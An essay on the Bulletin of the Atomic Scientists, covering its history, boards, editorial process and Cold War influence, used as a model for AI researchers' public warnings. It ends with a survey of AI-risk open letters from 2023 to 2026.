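# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a model for expert commentary on AI risk

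## What is the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and how does it work?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ("the Bulletin") is a US nonprofit that publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine about man-made threats to humanity. Its main subjects are nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies, including artificial intelligence. It also sets the Doomsday Clock, which uses the time left before midnight as a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. Scientists from the atomic bomb project started the Bulletin in 1945, and it has published ever since.

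AI researchers now warn the public about the technology they build, which makes the Bulletin a natural precedent. Many of their warnings concern frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable AI models. Some concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

The Bulletin began in Chicago in December 1945, four months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith founded it as a mimeographed newsletter with University of Chicago colleagues who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the bomb. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's Clock statement, also names Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer as founders, but Rabinowitch and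 Goldsmith did the editing. According to the Bulletin's "About us" page, the founders wanted to urge fellow scientists to help shape national and international policy, and to help the public understand what the bombings meant. They expected the bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents from the Pandora's Box of modern science," which left room from the start for the Bulletin to cover climate change and AI.

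### What it publishes, and who reads it

The website is free to read and carries analysis, opinion and interviews. It also carries the Nuclear Notebook, a column begun in 1987 that estimates the size and make-up of the world's nuclear arsenals. The Bulletin credits recent editions to Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda, Eliana Johns and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle.

The magazine is for subscribers and comes out every two months, usually with one theme per issue. Themes in 2025 included nuclear materials, pandemics and environmental tipping points, and *November 2026* (2026) is about the Trump administration's effect on climate science. The Bulletin stopped publishing regular print editions at the end of 2008, but it printed one issue in December 2025 for its 80th anniversary. It also runs events, including monthly webinars in 2025 and an annual gathering. The November 2025 gathering discussed AI as an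 existential risk, and its speakers included Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president.

The Bulletin says in its *2025 Annual Report* that its website has more than 500,000 readers a month and that 7,500 libraries around the world carry the magazine. About 46 percent of the website's visitors were under 35. The best figure for where readers live is a rough one from 2016. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, Bronson, who then ran the organization, estimated off the cuff that half the audience was outside the United States.

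Traffic is less even than a monthly average suggests. It surged in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. The year's most-read article, by the former US official Richard Nephew, argued that destroying the Fordow enrichment plant would not end the Iranian nuclear threat. It drew over 431,000 pageviews, while another article on the same conflict, also on the most-read list, drew 74,000. The Bulletin counted only 16,500 returning users for Nephew's piece, which suggests that most of its readers came for the news and were not regulars. The Bulletin evidently has a modest steady readership and a much larger one during crises in its field.

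### Who writes and who edits

Outside experts write most of the Bulletin's commentary. In a typical article from October 2026, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI systems could help to trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on cyber policy and emerging technologies at Stanford University. François Diaz-Maurin, who handles nuclear risk at the Bulletin, edited the article. Neither Slovic nor Lin builds AI models. "Scientist" now covers a wider group at the Bulletin than it did in 1945, when the people explaining the bomb had worked on it.

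The Bulletin also publishes essays by students and recent graduates in a feature called Voices of Tomorrow, and each year the editors give one of its authors the Leonard M. Rieser Award. The 2025 winner, Ethan Beaty, wrote about AI-generated misinformation in emergencies. The Bulletin appoints editorial fellows as well. *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026) invited applications in two subjects, biosecurity and disruptive technology including AI. The editor-in-chief chooses the fellows after consulting the chief executive and the editorial staff.

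The editors themselves are professional journalists. The Bulletin's page for tipsters, *Do you have a news tip?*, listed a separate editor for each main subject: nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity, and AI and disruptive technologies, the last of them Sara Goudarzi. According to the Bulletin's December 2013 announcement, *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin*, Mecklin had run the magazines Miller-McCune and High Country News. The Bulletin welcomed his successor, Sharon Weinberger, in *What's new at the Bulletin* in August 2026. She had moved from The Intercept to Foreign Policy, Yahoo News and then the Wall Street Journal, according to *Weinberger joins WSJ as national security editor* in Talking Biz News.

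The choice followed from the job description. *Editor-in-Chief*, the Bulletin's 2026 advertisement for the post, required a degree in journalism or a similar discipline, at least seven to ten years' experience in journalism and some experience of leading editorial teams. It did not require scientific training, and it listed an interest in nuclear risk, climate and AI as "strongly preferred." The Bulletin therefore leaves the final decision on every article to a journalist.

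### The three boards

That editor reports to the president and chief executive, Alexandra Bell, a former diplomat who worked on nuclear affairs at the US State Department. The Bulletin also has three boards with quite different jobs.

The Governing Board oversees the organization. Its chair, David Kuhlman, is a management consultant. The board's *Governance Committee* recruits new board members and evaluates the board's performance. The committee's members include a former banker, a trusts and estates lawyer, a radiation oncologist and a former environmental executive at General Electric. David Callaway, a former editor-in-chief of USA Today, also joined the board, as Starkey (2024) announced in *Callaway Climate Insights founder David Callaway joins the Bulletin's Governing Board*.

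The Science and Security Board supplies the expertise. It took its present form in 2008, when the old board of directors split in two. The Bulletin lists its duties on the page *Science and Security Board*:

- setting the hands of the Doomsday Clock
- representing the Bulletin in public, especially in the media
- serving as the editorial advisory board
- advising the staff on content and programs
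- tracking man-made existential threats for the Governing Board and the chief executive
- finding new contributors and new board members

A roster of the Science and Security Board from about 2024 lists 18 people. The chair was Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago astrophysicist, and Jerry Brown, the former governor of California, was executive chair. The rest were mostly climate scientists, nuclear policy scholars, biosecurity specialists and former officials. Two more people joined in 2026, as the Bulletin reported in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026). Lin had served before. Lewis, an expert on nuclear arsenals in Asia, advises the Bulletin on AI risk while also serving on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. That team tests the company's own models for dangerous abilities.

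The Board of Sponsors mostly adds to the Bulletin's standing. Existing members recruit leading figures in science and security "to reinforce the importance of the Bulletin's activities and publications" (Starkey 2024). Starkey's article welcomed Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, to the board. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was then the chair. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is also a member. The Science and Security Board consults the sponsors before it sets the Clock. The Bulletin counted eight Nobel laureates among the sponsors in January 2026, down from 14 in 2018.

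Formally, the Bulletin's boards advise its editor-in-chief on editorial matters. The Bulletin's job advertisement describes the editor-in-chief as the "final editorial authority" and asks that person to consult the Science and Security Board and the Board of Sponsors on existential risk. These roles overlap in the annual Clock statement, which the Science and Security Board issues but the editor-in-chief helps write and serves as principal editor.

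### How an article gets in

Either an editor asks an expert for an article or an author submits one. In both cases, under *The Bulletin's publishing contract and terms* (2023), the author and editors agree in writing on the subject, approximate length, format and due date, and the author grants the Bulletin exclusive worldwide rights to first publication.

The Bulletin's guidelines for writers set lengths of 800 to 1,300 words for online opinion pieces, 1,000 to 3,000 for online analyses, and 2,000 to 4,000 for most magazine articles. Writers must send a professional biography that shows why they are the right person for the subject, and they must document their claims with links or footnotes. The editors tell them not to submit research papers, though the Nuclear Notebook is something of an exception, since it reads more like a technical report than journalism.

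The topic also has to be big enough. Bronson said in her 2016 interview, for example, that the Bulletin would probably not publish on driverless cars but would be interested in computers that recode themselves and perhaps leave humans out of the picture.

According to the magazine's *Journal overview*, a page from 2018 or 2019, the editor appraises every manuscript first. The magazine does not use formal peer review, in which a journal sends a paper to anonymous specialists and publishes it only if they are satisfied. If an unsolicited article looks promising, the editor asks members of the Bulletin's network of experts for their opinion. The overview describes no such step for invited articles. For those, the safeguards are the author's reputation, the sources the author can show and the editor's judgment. Citation databases nonetheless treat the magazine as an academic journal. Its impact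 factor, a measure of how often other scholars cite it, was 1.9 in 2023.

The last stage is rewriting, which Bronson called a specialty of the house. Experts often send in dense research papers, and the staff turn them into something the public can follow. Bronson had seen the manuscripts as they arrived and said the published versions were often very different. It is easy to overlook how much the staff help scientists speak to the public.

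### Journalism with a cause

In many ways, the Bulletin works like any serious magazine. It has a tip line on the encrypted messaging app Signal, asks tipsters for "specific facts and evidence, not opinion," and wanted its new editor to expand its investigative reporting. But it also wants to bring about change, promising readers on its "About us" page, "We are not a debating society; we strive to fix problems." On the same page, it commits to being nonpartisan and says its only prejudice is being "opposed to extinction."

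Besides publishing, the Bulletin's staff promote its cause in ways that few newspapers would. In 2016 Bronson described the Bulletin as an advocate for science-based policy on existential issues as well as a source of information. The Bulletin reports that before the Clock announcement in January 2026, staff gave campaign groups outreach materials and suggested ways to use the Clock in their own work. The groups included the Arms Control Association, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI.

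The Bulletin is a poor model for anyone who wants a neutral forum on AI. Its editors may publish people who disagree about remedies, but the institution has already decided that the dangers are real and that people can reduce them. This doesn't make its reporting wrong, and readers can check its warhead estimates without sharing its hopes for disarmament.

### Five features to copy

AI researchers who want a Bulletin of their own could try to copy five of its features. A newsletter can have some of these without the others, such as scientists as authors but no symbol, or a famous symbol but no reliable data.

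- Scientist authorship: people who do or did the technical work write the commentary, usually with help from professional editors.
- Editorial independence: the editors decide what to publish, without direction from funders, owners, governments or the industry they cover.
- Continuity: one institution survives changes of staff, politics and subject, and keeps its archive, standards and readers.
- A steady factual record: the same publication returns to the same measurements year after year, as the Nuclear Notebook does with warheads.
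- A public symbol: people who never read an article can still grasp the warning, as they do with the Doomsday Clock.

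## What did the Bulletin achieve, and how can anyone tell?

The Bulletin's founders wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race, but within four years the Soviet Union had the bomb and the race had begun. That history gives some reason to doubt that the atomic scientists got results, though people who hold them up as an example for AI researchers tend to assume they did. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece, draws the lesson that scientists have "considerable influence and agency."

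The magazine may still have changed a law or public opinion, kept experts in conversation with each other, or supplied facts and arguments that other people used later. Each of these achievements would need its own evidence. A lively exchange between physicists, for instance, does not show that anyone in Congress paid attention.

### The campaign for civilian control

In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for governing atomic energy in peacetime. The bill proposed a part-time commission that could include military officers, and long prison terms for breaking its secrecy rules. Many Manhattan Project scientists thought this would leave the army in charge. The physicist Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey led the opposition. Scientists traveled to Washington to testify, brief senators and talk to reporters. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced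 a rival bill with a full-time civilian commission. By January 1946 the scientists' groups from the bomb sites had combined into the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for McMahon's bill.

The military's supporters won some changes, especially after news broke in February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The final Atomic Energy Act gave the armed forces a liaison committee and allowed the death penalty for the worst cases of atomic espionage. But it put five civilians in charge. President Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army the following January.

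The Bulletin can't have started this revolt, because its first issue came out on December 10, 1945, two months after the War Department's bill. The University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows that it then appeared roughly every two weeks until June 1946, often enough to follow a bill through its committees. Its publisher, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, also campaigned directly and sent speakers to public meetings, so the early Bulletin was close to a lobby's newsletter. It gave scientists at scattered laboratories a common stock of facts and arguments, and some of those scientists then persuaded politicians in person. Their lobbying got the Act through, and the Bulletin probably made that lobbying better.

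Writers also disagree about how much the scientists won. Samuel Day (1984), in *How We Learned to Love the Bomb*, counts the campaign as a success. Day had edited the Bulletin for four years in the 1970s, but he did not flatter the atomic scientists. The historian Paul Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, grants only that the Act created "the appearance of civilian control." Boyer has a point, since the civilians on the commission built a vast arsenal for the military. Still, Congress kept officers off the commission, as the scientists had asked.

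### The campaign for international control

Many of the same scientists cared more about a second goal, putting atomic energy under international control before other countries built bombs. They had argued for it before Hiroshima. In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory sent the secretary of war a secret memo, known as the Franck Report after the group's chairman, the physicist James Franck. They warned that science could offer no good defense against nuclear weapons and that only a political agreement between nations could provide one. Howard, a philosopher of science at Notre Dame, credits Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's future editor, with writing much of the report.

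For a few months the idea had official backing. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. In March a US government panel published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international authority run every dangerous step of the process, from the uranium mines onward. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a revised plan to the UN in June, with added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and by the end of the year the talks had stalled.

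Zia Mian (2015), in *Out of the nuclear shadow*, blames both governments, because the Americans would not give up their monopoly and the Soviets would not give up their right to build bombs while the Americans had them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe, a physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, still listed Baruch's plan among the missed opportunities of the nuclear age.

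The two campaigns make a useful comparison because they ran in the same months with many of the same scientists, and the Bulletin covered both. They differed in whose agreement they needed. Congress could settle civilian control on its own, and American scientists could lobby senators in person. International control also needed Stalin's consent, but the scientists had no way to lobby him, and better articles would hardly have changed that.

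### Did the scientists frighten people in the wrong direction?

The scientists thought they might still win if enough citizens understood the danger, because those citizens would make their governments act. In January 1947 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose members included Einstein, Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling, wrote that the only hope of control lay in "the aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world."

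The campaigners roused people mainly by scaring them. Boyer reports that Urey opened an article in the popular magazine Collier's with the words "I write this to frighten you." In a 1947 Reader's Digest story, a radioactive mist left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. A Chicago radio program described troops sealing off the ruins of the city and letting nobody return. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and to add some science.

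Most of this reached the public through mass magazines and radio, with the Bulletin playing a minor part. Bertrand Russell, who admired the Bulletin, complained in the 1950s that its circulation was very small because it appealed only to people who wanted to know rather than to shout. He saw no sign that warnings like those in the magazine had affected the average voter or congressman. The editors were interested in public opinion, and in June 1947 they published Sylvia Eberhart's report on American attitudes to the bomb, according to the history of the magazine in Scoop's *I Told You So. You Damned Fools*. But a survey of what people believed can't separate the effect of a small magazine from that of Hiroshima, Collier's and the evening news.

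In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and most Americans backed him. This was close to the opposite of what the scientists wanted. In a Bulletin editorial a year later, Rabinowitch concluded that the campaign had been worse than a failure. He wrote that the public was "half-educated." People had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the way out, and scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred."

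Rabinowitch was still pessimistic in 1963, when he and Grodzins collected the best of the Bulletin's articles from 1945 to 1962 in *The atomic age*. They divided the early years into "Failure," "Peril" and "Fear." These headings roughly follow the order of events, in which international control failed, an arms race followed, and frightened Americans put their trust in bigger bombs. If Rabinowitch had thought that his magazine had changed the course of the Cold War, he would surely have chosen other headings.

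Boyer agrees with Rabinowitch and goes further. He thinks the terror the scientists had cultivated helped produce the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood they deplored, and that by 1950 they had lost most of their influence over public opinion. The claim that they lost influence is easier to accept than the claim about what the terror produced. The Soviet bomb and the Korean War would have frightened Americans even without Urey's warnings, and Boyer himself says that Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria also weakened the scientists' movement. Proving that the scientists fueled the arms race is as hard as proving that they restrained it. Rabinowitch's testimony still deserves some weight, because he was judging his own work and had good reason to be kinder.

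The Bulletin's editors were willing to print criticism of their founders. Boyer first published this argument there in January 1986, when a new generation of antinuclear activists was trying the same tactics. The same issue carried *Scared stiff – or scared into action* (1986), which was meant to help peace activists speak to the public without deepening "psychic numbing," in which people shut out a danger too large to think about. It recommended anger, love, hope and action.

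### Three warnings from outside the magazine

Scientists have written short warnings signed by famous people, like today's open letters on AI, since the atomic bomb was developed. Three of these warnings give some idea of what scientists could do without a magazine.

| Warning | Who signed | What they asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition (July 1945) | 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory | No atomic attack on Japan unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them | Truman never saw it, and the army kept it secret for years |
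| Russell–Einstein Manifesto (July 1955) | 11 people, most of them Nobel laureates | Governments should renounce war as a way to settle disputes, and scientists should meet to assess the danger | Scientists from both blocs began to meet in 1957 |
| Pauling's petition (1957–58) | Eventually more than 11,000 scientists from 49 countries | An international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs | Pauling delivered it to the UN in January 1958; a partial test ban followed in 1963 |

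The Bulletin did not exist when Szilard wrote his petition, and the signers had no public outlet. In a 1971 letter to the New York Times, which Mian quotes, Rabinowitch recalled sleepless nights before Hiroshima when he thought of revealing the plan to the American people through a newspaper. Looking back, he felt he would have been right to do it. Once he had his own magazine, the Bulletin, it printed the Franck Report in its issue of May 1, 1946. This was too late to affect the decision to use the bomb, but it showed that scientists inside the project had objected beforehand and had predicted an arms race.

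Pauling's was the most successful of the three, helped greatly by events. In March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll with a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, which can cause cancer, was turning up in wheat and milk, as Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). A petition against testing now concerned the food people ate every day. Pauling kept campaigning for years, and in April 1962 he picketed the White House before going inside for President Kennedy's dinner for Nobel laureates. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

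The Bulletin's contribution to public knowledge of fallout is fairly easy to trace. In late 1954 and early 1955, the physicist Ralph Lapp, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, used it to publish estimates of how far dangerous fallout from the new bombs could spread. The Atomic Energy Commission had so far told the public very little. Journalists and campaigners needed numbers from someone who understood the physics and did not answer to the commission, and Lapp supplied them. The Saturday Evening Post's feature on fallout as "the silent killer" reached far more people than the Bulletin did, but it served a different purpose.

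The test ban also complicates Boyer's warning about fear. Boyer himself writes in *Fallout* that public alarm, mobilized by activists, played a "crucial role" in creating pressure for the treaty. One likely reason fear helped in 1963, after failing in 1947, is that the second campaign gave frightened people something specific to demand. Parents who worried about strontium-90 in milk could ask their government to stop testing in the atmosphere, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. "International control" would have required far more of everyone. The success also had a downside, because testing continued underground and much of the public stopped paying attention.

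Mian argues from such cases that the scientists had some success when they joined forces with large public movements, and little when they relied on private advice. The secret memos of 1945 did not change policy, and neither did the 1949 report in which Oppenheimer and other government advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb. If Mian is right, a magazine for experts is only part of what a campaign needs.

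### Keeping experts in conversation

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from East and West first met in July 1957. Participants came as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, and talked in private, so they could try out ideas on the other side without committing anyone to them. Some of them had influence with officials at home.

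The Bulletin was connected to Pugwash mainly through people. Rabinowitch had called for international discussions among scientists for years, and in September 1951 he gathered an informal group in Chicago during a nuclear physics conference. He later served on the committee that organized the Pugwash conferences. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who led Pugwash and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it, credited Rabinowitch's enthusiasm with making many of the meetings happen. Ruth Adams, who began as Rabinowitch's research assistant and twice edited the Bulletin, also worked on both. In Mecklin (2025), *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, the magazine's former director Kennette Benedict remembers that Adams, usually the only woman in a room of physicists, would start a sentence and then slowly light a pipe so that everyone had to wait for her to finish.

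Through editing the Bulletin, Rabinowitch had come to know nearly everyone in the field and had a reason to write to them. This helped Pugwash, though the magazine did not create it. Russell wrote the manifesto, Rotblat did much of the organizing, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. It is easy to overlook that editors of a specialist magazine build up contacts who can be useful for things other than publishing.

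The magazine was also a meeting place. In *American scientists as public citizens*, a history of its first 70 years, David Kaiser and Benjamin Wilson (2015) call it a "discussion forum" and a "sounding board" for nuclear-age debates that ran from atomic espionage to missile defense. They also credit its contributors with defending the political freedom of science. They wrote the history for the Bulletin's anniversary, so some warmth is natural, but they emphasize the magazine's role in hosting arguments, which is a more modest achievement than winning them.

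Wilson has since become more critical of the people who took part. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he argues that the elite scientists who advised on arms control "wore a progressive face" but ended up protecting the existing system. Day had made a similar complaint four decades earlier. When he arrived at the Bulletin in 1974, he needed a glossary to follow the debate, and he came to think that arms-control experts had taught Americans to live with the bomb instead of getting rid of it. On this view, keeping experts in conversation can do harm, because they may come to agree on what counts as a realistic proposal and shut everyone else out.

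The Bulletin published Wilson's article accusing Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin of serving a missile defense system that they criticized in public. In April 2026 the historian Barton Bernstein challenged the article on the Bulletin's website. He argued that Bethe's position in a key letter was "very ambiguous" and that Bethe may well have been endorsing a $63 million cut. He also asked whether anyone at the Bulletin had carefully read the documents that Wilson relied on. The question is awkward for the Bulletin because it has no formal peer review, but readers could at least find both the accusation and Bernstein's response there.

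### What would have happened without it?

To know what the Bulletin achieved, one would have to know how the Cold War would have gone without it. Others were doing something similar to nearly every important thing the magazine did. If Rabinowitch and Goldsmith had never started their newsletter, the Federation of American Scientists would still have lobbied for McMahon's bill, and Collier's would still have printed Urey. Oppenheimer's *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), one of the best-known pieces the Bulletin ever ran, also appeared in Foreign Affairs the same month. Rabinowitch would probably have found another way to bring scientists together.

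The large political outcomes also have too many causes to easily isolate the Bulletin's effect. The test ban followed a decade of fallout scares, but also the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave Kennedy and Khrushchev their own reasons to want an agreement. Mian treats the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, as one result of the mass movement for a nuclear freeze. Boyer holds that Reagan had already undercut that movement in 1983 by proposing a shield against missiles. Both may be partly right, but historians who disagree about what millions of marchers achieved are unlikely to be able to measure the effect of one magazine.

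The Doomsday Clock doesn't show the Bulletin's influence either, because its hands record what the Bulletin's leaders think of the state of the world. The leaders moved the hands back in 1963 because governments had signed a treaty, and they would have moved them just as far if no diplomat had ever read the magazine. People have still tried to use the Clock as evidence of influence. When the hands stood at 11:48 in the 1960s, Time's *Magazines: Turning Back the Clock* described the minutes gained since the 1950s as "a strange triumph for the magazine."

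Scientists as a group clearly gained political standing. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1962, warned that scientists' political advice "cannot be considered Olympian." The warning would have been unnecessary if scientists had no influence. They exercised that influence in the Bulletin, but also in congressional hearings, on advisory committees and in the popular press.

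The Bulletin's best-documented effect is supplying facts and arguments, such as Lapp's fallout estimates, the Franck Report and, later, the Nuclear Notebook. The 1963 anthology runs to more than 600 pages, and Google has put back issues online from 1945 onward, so anyone can check who argued what, and when. There is also good evidence that the Bulletin served as a forum. There is a plausible case that it helped with the 1946 Act, but very little evidence that it influenced public opinion in the early years.

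This ranking partly reflects which evidence survives. A magazine leaves a complete record of what it published, and later writers cite it. A conversation at Pugwash that changed a Soviet adviser's mind might have mattered more than any of those articles and still have left no record.

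## What can open letters and short statements do?

AI researchers have issued their best-known warnings as open letters, much like Szilard's and Pauling's petitions. An open letter is a public demand or warning signed by many people and usually issued once. An expert statement is a very short open letter that gives a shared judgment without reasons or remedies.

Typically, a nonprofit drafts the text, collects famous people's signatures in private, then publishes everything at once and invites others to sign. Reporters often seem to get advance notice. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is time-stamped 12:01 a.m. New York time on the day the letter it covers came out. Most coverage comes within days. The wording is then more or less fixed, because nobody can change it without going back to every signer.

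### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The institute's founders include Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, who also sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. The signers also wanted governments to make companies liable for harm caused by AI, pay for more safety research and set up new regulators (Fortune, 2023). Over 1,100 people had signed by March 29, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that the total passed 30,000 within a year.

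No frontier developer paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Companies have since trained many models far more powerful than GPT-4, so the main demand failed. The lesser demands have fared somewhat better. Several US states now have laws on frontier AI safety, for instance, though it would be hard to show that the letter led to them.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted about a hundred of the earliest signers to ask why they had signed, and described the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of the people they heard from thought AI was about to threaten humanity's survival. Many doubted that companies would pause for six months, or that a pause would help much. A common worry was how fast Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were racing each other, and signing was a way to get the public and governments to notice.

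This was a small, early group, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Still, their answers show that signing a letter doesn't always mean agreeing with all of it. Journalists treated the letter as a prediction of doom endorsed by thousands of experts, but some of those experts disagreed with parts of it and signed because no other letter was available.

### The 22-word statement

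Two months later, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on human extinction. Its signers wanted the world to make preventing extinction by AI a "global priority," as it does with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of companies building the technology, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

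The signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* did not ask for any particular action. On its web page, the organizers explain that they wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people all hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out." He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers," when many of their colleagues privately had the same worries.

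By that standard the statement worked. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. It's harder to tell whether the risk has become a global priority. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, and the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI. Most of this attention surely came from what AI systems had done in the meantime, but politicians now say in public roughly what the signers said in 2023.

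### The call for red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, another group of organizers launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line here is something that AI systems must never do, or that people must never do with them. The lead organizers came from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.

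More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed the call at its launch, and the totals are now over 300 people and 90 organizations. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. They also include several leading Chinese figures, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Their support matters because the proposal needs China's consent.

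The organizers give examples of red lines, such as a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but say their campaign does not endorse any specific ones. Scientists and diplomats would have to work those out. Leaving the red lines unspecified helped attract signers, but it left most of the hard bargaining to a 15-month period when governments had many other priorities.

With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached the agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still calling for red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In late November,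 Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even if they did, they would be almost a year late. The two leading AI powers have come closest to progress with a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation also mentions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

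On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement whose signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea.

The unusual mix of signatories included Hinton, Yao, Prince Harry, the singer Kate Bush, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. In its newsletter the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and counted over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015.

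No such ban exists. The US government has, if anything, moved in the opposite direction. In the same UN speech, Trump called AI in general "super intelligence" and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

Public support may be less of an obstacle. The organizers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer list of demands from March, published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters in which 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions had been met. Campaigners' polls need some caution because the wording of a question can easily change the answer, and few voters have had to weigh a ban against its drawbacks. The statement's other condition, scientific consensus, is vaguer because the signers did not say who would decide that scientists had reached one, or how.

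### The declaration in Rome

The Nobel laureates who met near Rome in July 2026 brought the nuclear and AI campaigns together. The Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that two groups that work to prevent nuclear war initiated the assembly and the Vatican hosted it. The preamble to the laureates' declaration, in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), states that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, and adds, "We failed."

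Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that participants called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. They also wanted frontier AI developers to slow down together.

*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that "over a dozen" laureates signed the document in Rome on July 16. More than 200 people affirmed the text, and Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and prize-winning organizations among the participants, so it is easy to overstate how many laureates signed.

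Governments have not agreed to the treaty. The narrowest part of the demand may be the easiest to achieve, because the United States and China have already accepted the principle that AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. Abolition is no closer, although scientists have been asking for it since 1945.

### The employees' letter

The most important letter of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, came less than two weeks later. In it, employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon do AI research by itself, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

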